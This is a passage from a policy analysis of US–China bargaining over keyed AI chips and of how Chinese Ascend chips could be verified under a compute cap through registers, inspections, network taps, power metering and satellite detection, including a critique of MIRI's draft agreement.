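American chipmakers might also lose customers outside China. CSIS warns that built-in controls could drive buyers to suppliers they see as more neutral, and that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel might benefit. It notes that European and Asian firms responded to the Clipper chip by advertising alternatives on privacy and sovereignty grounds.

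These customers matter far more to NVIDIA than China does. Its revenue outside the licensed China trade was about $113 billion last quarter. If keys cost it 2.1% of that revenue, it would lose as much as it earned from selling Hopper chips to China.

However, buyers have fewer alternatives to NVIDIA today than they had to Clipper, which was only an encryption device. No company in the countries that CSIS names makes AI chips at anything near NVIDIA's scale, and Huawei can't meet demand at home. If Washington required keys in all American chips, buyers couldn't avoid them by switching to AMD or Google either. The risk would grow if Huawei had chips to spare, or if Washington required keys only in NVIDIA's products.

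Joint keys might put off fewer foreign buyers than purely American keys would, because Washington could not order a shutdown on its own. But buyers in India or Japan might object to giving Beijing any say over their data centres. Customers would probably care most about what happened when the two governments disagreed, and long-lasting licences would reassure them more than requiring a second government's signature.

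### What Washington can still offer or withhold

As long as HBM is scarce in China, it is Washington's most useful leverage over Huawei's production. Washington could, for example, let Samsung and SK Hynix sell HBM to Huawei only for use in keyed Ascends. A million stacks would supply 250,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about 130,000 H100e. Inspectors could compare the number of stacks delivered with the number of keyed chips produced.

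This offer would suit a reciprocal bargain better than more H200s would, because it would help Huawei instead of competing with it. But it would also strengthen Huawei, which American controls are meant to hold back. The offer's value to Beijing will fall as CXMT expands, and Washington would need South Korea's cooperation.

Leverage over lithography should last longer. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, so SMIC will probably remain a long way behind TSMC for the rest of the decade. But lithography machines are a poor thing to trade for keys, because Washington couldn't take them back if Beijing later broke the agreement, although it could press the Dutch government to stop ASML from supplying spare parts and servicing. Washington would also be giving up its most durable advantage, so the agreement would have to be worth a great deal.

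Rented computing is easier to offer in stages. The Commerce Department could license a data centre in Malaysia for one year, on condition that its chips were keyed, and refuse to renew it if Beijing stopped cooperating. If overseas centres really supply 30% of Chinese firms' computing power, Beijing would find the offer hard to ignore.

The new rule has already somewhat weakened this leverage as a threat, since Chinese firms are now planning for a future without rented American chips. Washington can still offer relief. However, the market may be shrinking even without a government order. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* reports that NVIDIA has allegedly told operators to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their business. At least two of NVIDIA's server partners have also suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia, according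 to the Maybank analyst.

### What Beijing can still offer or withhold

Beijing's best-known source of leverage is rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for motors, weapons and industrial machines. China refines most of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, then suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce with Washington. The quick truce suggests the threat worked.

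Beijing has since used the same tool more selectively. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on ten American companies, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response* (Kok, 2026) describes the controls as retaliation for a Pentagon blacklist. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*, they are largely symbolic for Chinese magnet exports. But they could raise costs for American companies trying to build a supply chain outside China.

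Those companies are trying to reduce US reliance on Chinese rare earths, as Huawei is trying to reduce China's reliance on American chips. If they succeed, the United States will lose less when Beijing cuts off supplies, and Beijing's leverage will fall. Mines and refineries take years to build, so both countries are racing to become self-sufficient first.

The two threats may also partly cancel out. If Washington restricts chips and Beijing responds by restricting rare earths, both sides' payoffs without a deal fall, and the split depends on whose falls further. After the November rule, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "economic coercion" (Xinhua report in 蔺, 2026, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures while asking for talks. The trade truce is due to end in January 2027, which will give both sides a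 chance to add chips to a wider negotiation.

Beijing has less to gain from threatening to export its own AI chips, because Huawei has few to spare. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 GB300s Washington planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. A large supply of unkeyed Ascends would let other countries avoid the regime, so Washington would value a promise to sell only keyed ones abroad.

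Beijing's most important asset in a reciprocal bargain is its consent, because American technology cannot put a joint key in Huawei's Ascend chips unless Huawei and the Chinese government agree. Some analysts also think Xi is already negotiating from a stronger position. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), they see little that Trump has gained from the three summits this year.

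### Does Washington's position weaken with delay?

Delay probably hurts Washington most in the sales bargain, because Huawei should be able to make far more chips with Chinese HBM by 2028. Going without a deal may therefore be unusually bad for China now, while foreign memory is running out, Chinese memory is only starting to arrive and the new rule is cutting off access to rented chips. If Washington wants to trade computing power for keys, it will probably get better terms in the next two years than in 2030.

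The American lead in computing power should last. Even in Epoch AI's most optimistic case for 2030, Huawei's output stays far behind NVIDIA's. Huawei also won't have a chip close to NVIDIA's B200 until late 2028, about four years after the B200 arrived. Washington can therefore wait if it mainly cares about staying ahead.

If the agreement caps training runs, the effect of delay depends on the limit. China can already exceed 10²⁴ operations with a few hundred H100e, so delaying a cap at that level would lose little. Delay matters more for a limit of 10²⁷. A 90-day run of that size would take more than a third of Huawei's 2026 output but less than 3% of what it could make in the optimistic case for 2030. Washington would then have far more unkeyed chips to worry about, and Beijing could ask for more in return for keying new ones.

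The pace of AI progress could change these calculations. If American developers expect to gain a decisive advantage before China catches up, Washington may see little need for a deal. Beijing would then have more reason to settle early, even on poor terms. If progress slows, waiting helps Beijing because Huawei has more time to become a real alternative to NVIDIA.

The first Ascend chip that could realistically contain the key mechanism is due in 2028, and by then Washington's offer of memory or rented computing will be worth less than it is today. But if Washington delivered everything now in return for a promise, Beijing could wait until Chinese supply had grown and then refuse to install the keys. Spreading the benefits out would be safer. Washington could issue one-year licences for overseas computing and renew them only if Huawei had met the next deadline, such as opening a design to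 inspection or producing a first batch of keyed chips.

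## How could Chinese chips be checked without keys?

The first Ascend chips with joint keys could not realistically appear before 2028, and by then Huawei will have sold millions without them. Inspectors would have to check those chips from the outside, by counting them, visiting the buildings that hold them, and measuring the data and power they use. These methods work on any chip, and some could start within months. They have a fair chance of catching training runs that exceed a cap of 10²⁷ operations. A cap of 10²⁴ would be much harder to verify, because a developer could break it with only a few hundred chips hidden in an ordinary building.

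*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a conference paper, sorts ten methods by the access they need. Satellites and other intelligence tools need little or no cooperation from the country being checked, inspections need its permission, and some methods need rules about the hardware itself. Most of the methods useful for checking Ascend chips would need Beijing's permission.

### Registers of chips and factories

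China could start by listing the serial number and location of each of its AI chips, and the factories that make them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors then visit a random selection of these sites. They would look for unregistered clusters at data centres and for production lines making unregistered chips at factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

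A register contains only what owners declare. Aarne and Petrie warn that governments may be able to make companies falsify their records, and this would be easier with Ascends than with NVIDIA chips. Washington can compare a Chinese declaration of NVIDIA chips with NVIDIA's sales records, but the designer, the foundry and nearly all the buyers of Ascends are in China. Outsiders also have little other data to check a declaration against. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China without identifying which companies own them.

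### Inspectors and cameras in data centres

With Beijing's permission, inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Inspecting a few large sites is easier than inspecting thousands of small ones, so under some proposals owners would have to move small clusters into larger, monitored buildings and use them over the internet.

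Cameras can't show what a chip is computing, but inspectors could limit what chips can do by slowing the connections between groups of them. This would hinder training more than use, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a finished model sends its users only short streams of text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

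This would work poorly against a cap of 10²⁴ on Ascends. A single CloudMatrix system, with 384 chips, can reach the cap in a little over three months, so slowing the links between systems would not be enough. Inspectors would also have to divide each system into smaller groups, which would take away much of what Huawei gains by connecting so many weak chips. Even a group of 128 Ascend 910Cs has about 100 H100e and could reach 10²⁴ in nine or ten months.

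### Network traffic and power use

To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors could attach devices to the cables between them. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how this could work without revealing secrets:

1. A network tap copies the data passing between servers and computes a hash of it.
2. The United States receives only the hash, and the Chinese operator keeps the data.
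3. Later, the United States picks some hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching data into computers with no outside connection.
4. Those computers re-run the job to check that it produces the same traffic. They release only an answer in a format that both sides have agreed, such as whether the job followed the rules.

The operator can't substitute other data in the third step, because its hash would not match. The random checks can also cover only a small share of the records. If a forbidden run left 50,000 false records and the United States checked one record in 10,000, the chance of missing all the false ones would be about 0.7%.

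Cankaya's design, which is still a working draft, doesn't require anyone to trust the Ascend chips, but it needs guards and inspectors to make sure nobody bypasses the taps. The taps would have to cover the fast links inside each CloudMatrix, which use Huawei's own networking technology. The isolated computers would probably need Ascend chips too, since different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation.

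Power meters offer a cruder check. Baker and colleagues suggest using them to estimate how much computing was done and comparing this with the total for all declared jobs. Any computing that the declared jobs don't account for could be a hidden training run.

However, the remainder could be very small. Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 81,000 H100e, which can supply 175 million H100e-hours in 90 days. At 40% of full speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 694,000 H100e-hours, or 0.4% of that total. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the site's computing to rule out such a run. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take about four times as much computing as Horinger can do in 90 days, so small accounting errors wouldn't matter.

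Researchers are also trying to recognise individual jobs from a chip's electric current. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an experiment in which a sensor on the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 measured the current about 200,000 times a second, so that a verifier could compare it with recordings of permitted jobs. The researchers tried several ways of disguising training, but did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat the detector. Inspectors would need new recordings for each Ascend model. An operator could corrupt these by secretly running training while the inspectors recorded a permitted job, a trick the experiment included.

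Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around technical methods like these until research advances substantially. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), data-centre verification is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One version would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified.

### Memory and chipmaking tools

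Inspectors could also estimate how many chips exist from what goes into them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible, but their case depends on TSMC, ASML and the three big HBM makers, whereas new Ascend chips use logic dies from SMIC and, increasingly, Chinese memory.

HBM is scarce in China, so counting stacks at CXMT and the packaging plants would be a useful check on the number of 950DTs. But the count would miss 950PRs, smuggled memory and any supplier Huawei had not declared.

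Lithography machines are harder to hide than chips, and ASML knows how many it has sold to China. Inspectors could check the registered machines to learn roughly how many wafers SMIC could process, but not how many of those wafers were used for Ascend chips, because the same lines also make Huawei's phone chips. Foreign sales records will also cover less of the equipment as Chinese toolmakers improve.

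### What intelligence agencies could find

Satellites can find data centres without permission, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to weaken below 10,000 H100e, or about 10 megawatts. One automated classifier identified every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100e the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre container.

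A site with 10,000 H100e would need about three days to reach 10²⁴ operations but eight years to reach 10²⁷. Reaching 10²⁷ within two years would take 40,000 H100e. That is four times the size satellites reliably detect, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of up to 100,000 H100e. Intelligence agencies would therefore also look for unusual electricity use, intercept communications, and recruit engineers or builders who knew about a secret site. Whistleblowers may offer the best chance of finding a small Ascend cluster, but they would take a large personal risk in China.

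According to an article in War on the Rocks, negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests. They instead signed a treaty in 1963 that left out underground tests, which needed intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could likewise cap training runs at 10²⁷ operations and leave smaller runs alone.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The fullest plan for verification without special chips is a draft US–China agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The plan relies on inspectors, with mechanisms inside chips as an optional addition.

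The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can see the code and data.

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100e into declared facilities, and would update its register at least every 90 days. The draft names the CloudMatrix 384 as an example of a covered cluster, and four eight-chip Ascend 950 servers would be just over the limit. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory and cover HBM, logic dies, testing and packaging. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

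The limit of 16 H100e is meant to make forbidden training too slow to be worthwhile. Scher and colleagues assume chips run at half their full 8-bit speed. The last column of this table instead assumes 40% of 16-bit speed, like the other training times given here.

| Operations | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100e, half of 8-bit speed | Time on 16 H100e, 40% of 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Training above this needs approval | 7.3 days | 18 days |
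| 10²³ | Ban on further training of existing models | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on training runs | 2 years | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues give times of 7.3 days and two years, and both are correct. But by the same arithmetic, a cluster small enough to stay undeclared could break the ban on further training in 73 days.

The deadlines are also somewhat inconsistent. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find and move every covered cluster, but in an appendix, the search for clusters between 16 and 100 H100e is expected to last into the second year. By the draft's figures, 100 H100e could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days.

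The biggest weakness is in the rules for inspecting suspicious sites. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only if the agreement's Executive Council approved each inspection by consensus. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so Beijing could veto an inspection of its own secret data centre. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as its model, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it.

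Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist and propose working up to it through voluntary disclosure and trials. The two governments are at a much earlier stage. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how even their November pledge on military decisions will work.

### Following one batch of Ascends

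Suppose SMIC prints dies for Ascend 950DTs on 100 wafers under an agreement like MIRI's. The quantities below assume 140 dies per wafer, a 20% die yield, two logic dies and four HBM stacks per chip, and a 20% package failure rate.

| Step | What the companies declare | How inspectors check it |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC prints the dies | 100 wafers with 14,000 dies | Cameras and observers count the wafers |
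| SMIC tests the dies | 2,800 work and 11,200 fail | Observers watch the tests and the destruction of failed dies |
| CXMT delivers memory | 5,600 HBM stacks | Inspectors compare CXMT's records with the packaging plant's |
| The packaging plant assembles the chips | 1,120 work and 280 fail | Inspectors register the working chips and witness the destruction of the others |
| Huawei ships the chips | 1,120 chips and their destination | Inspectors get 14 days' notice and can travel with the shipment |
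| The data centre installs them | 140 servers with eight chips each | Inspectors match the serial numbers to the register |
| The operator uses them | A list of jobs | Network taps, power meters and repeated calculations |
| The operator retires them | 1,120 old chips | Inspectors certify their destruction |

The finished chips have a combined computing power of about 570 H100e, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in seven weeks, so even one small batch matters under a strict cap.

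SMIC's die tests are probably the easiest place to cheat. If the true yield were 22%, SMIC could hide 280 working dies. After packaging losses, these would make 112 chips, or 57 H100e, more than three times the threshold for declaring a cluster. Assembling the dies into 950DTs would also take 560 HBM stacks, which the memory count might reveal. Huawei could avoid that check by using the dies in 950PRs.

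### Inspections or keys?

Inspections could start much sooner than keys could be added to Ascend chips. Cankaya wants a system that governments could install in weeks or months, and MIRI's draft allows 120 days to declare existing clusters. However, the quickest methods, counting chips and monitoring them with cameras, show where the chips are but not what they compute.

Once a system is running, inspections are also more intrusive than keyed chips. American officials would work inside Chinese data centres, which is close to what Yao and Li of Fudan University call an American "enclave". Keyed chips could send signed reports without a permanent foreign presence, although inspectors would still have to oversee the chips' production.

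With inspections, Washington wouldn't have to trust a security circuit that Huawei designed, but Beijing would have to accept American monitoring devices beside its most valuable models. Cankaya's system would reduce the risk of leaks by giving the operator a copy of everything the devices send out, though Beijing would still worry about hidden transmitters.

Most inspections can detect a violation but not stop it. Horinger could pass 10²⁴ operations in under nine hours, before inspectors had finished inquiring about a suspicious reading. On a keyed chip, an expired licence would stop the chip without anyone's cooperation. Slower cables can also prevent some large runs, and MIRI's draft requires owners to switch off chips that inspectors can't verify, but a government that has decided to break the agreement could undo both measures.

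### Would a mixed regime be fair to both sides?

The two governments could put joint keys in new American-designed chips and rely on inspections for Chinese ones. They would not have to wait for Ascend chips with keys, and Huawei would not have to change its designs.

The arrangement would probably be reciprocal enough if the keys only verified what chips had done. China would get signed reports from American chips, and the United States would get inspection results from Chinese ones. The signed reports would be more precise, so the United States would need frequent access to Chinese chips to make up the difference. If either government cut off the information, the other could treat that as a violation and leave the arrangement.

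Relying on inspectors to check Chinese chips would not be reciprocal if the keys also controlled operating licences. Beijing could then stop American chips from running, but if it expelled the inspectors, Washington could only protest. A jointly guarded power switch at each Chinese data centre would be a poor substitute for keys, because Chinese forces could seize it.

Beijing might object that only China would have foreign inspectors. The fairest answer is to apply the same rule everywhere: keyed chips report on themselves, and inspectors check the rest. American data centres would then need inspectors too, at least for the first few years, while many of their older chips still lacked keys. NVIDIA chips in Chinese data centres would need fewer inspections once they had keys.

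China would still have more inspectors for longer, since most of its new chips would have no keys. Beijing could reduce the number of inspectors by adding keys to Ascends later. Aarne and Petrie would also let the parties lower the size limit on unkeyed clusters if oversight proved weak. Inspections and the size limit would make unkeyed chips less convenient to own, so a Chinese company that disliked keys would have less reason to switch from NVIDIA to Huawei.
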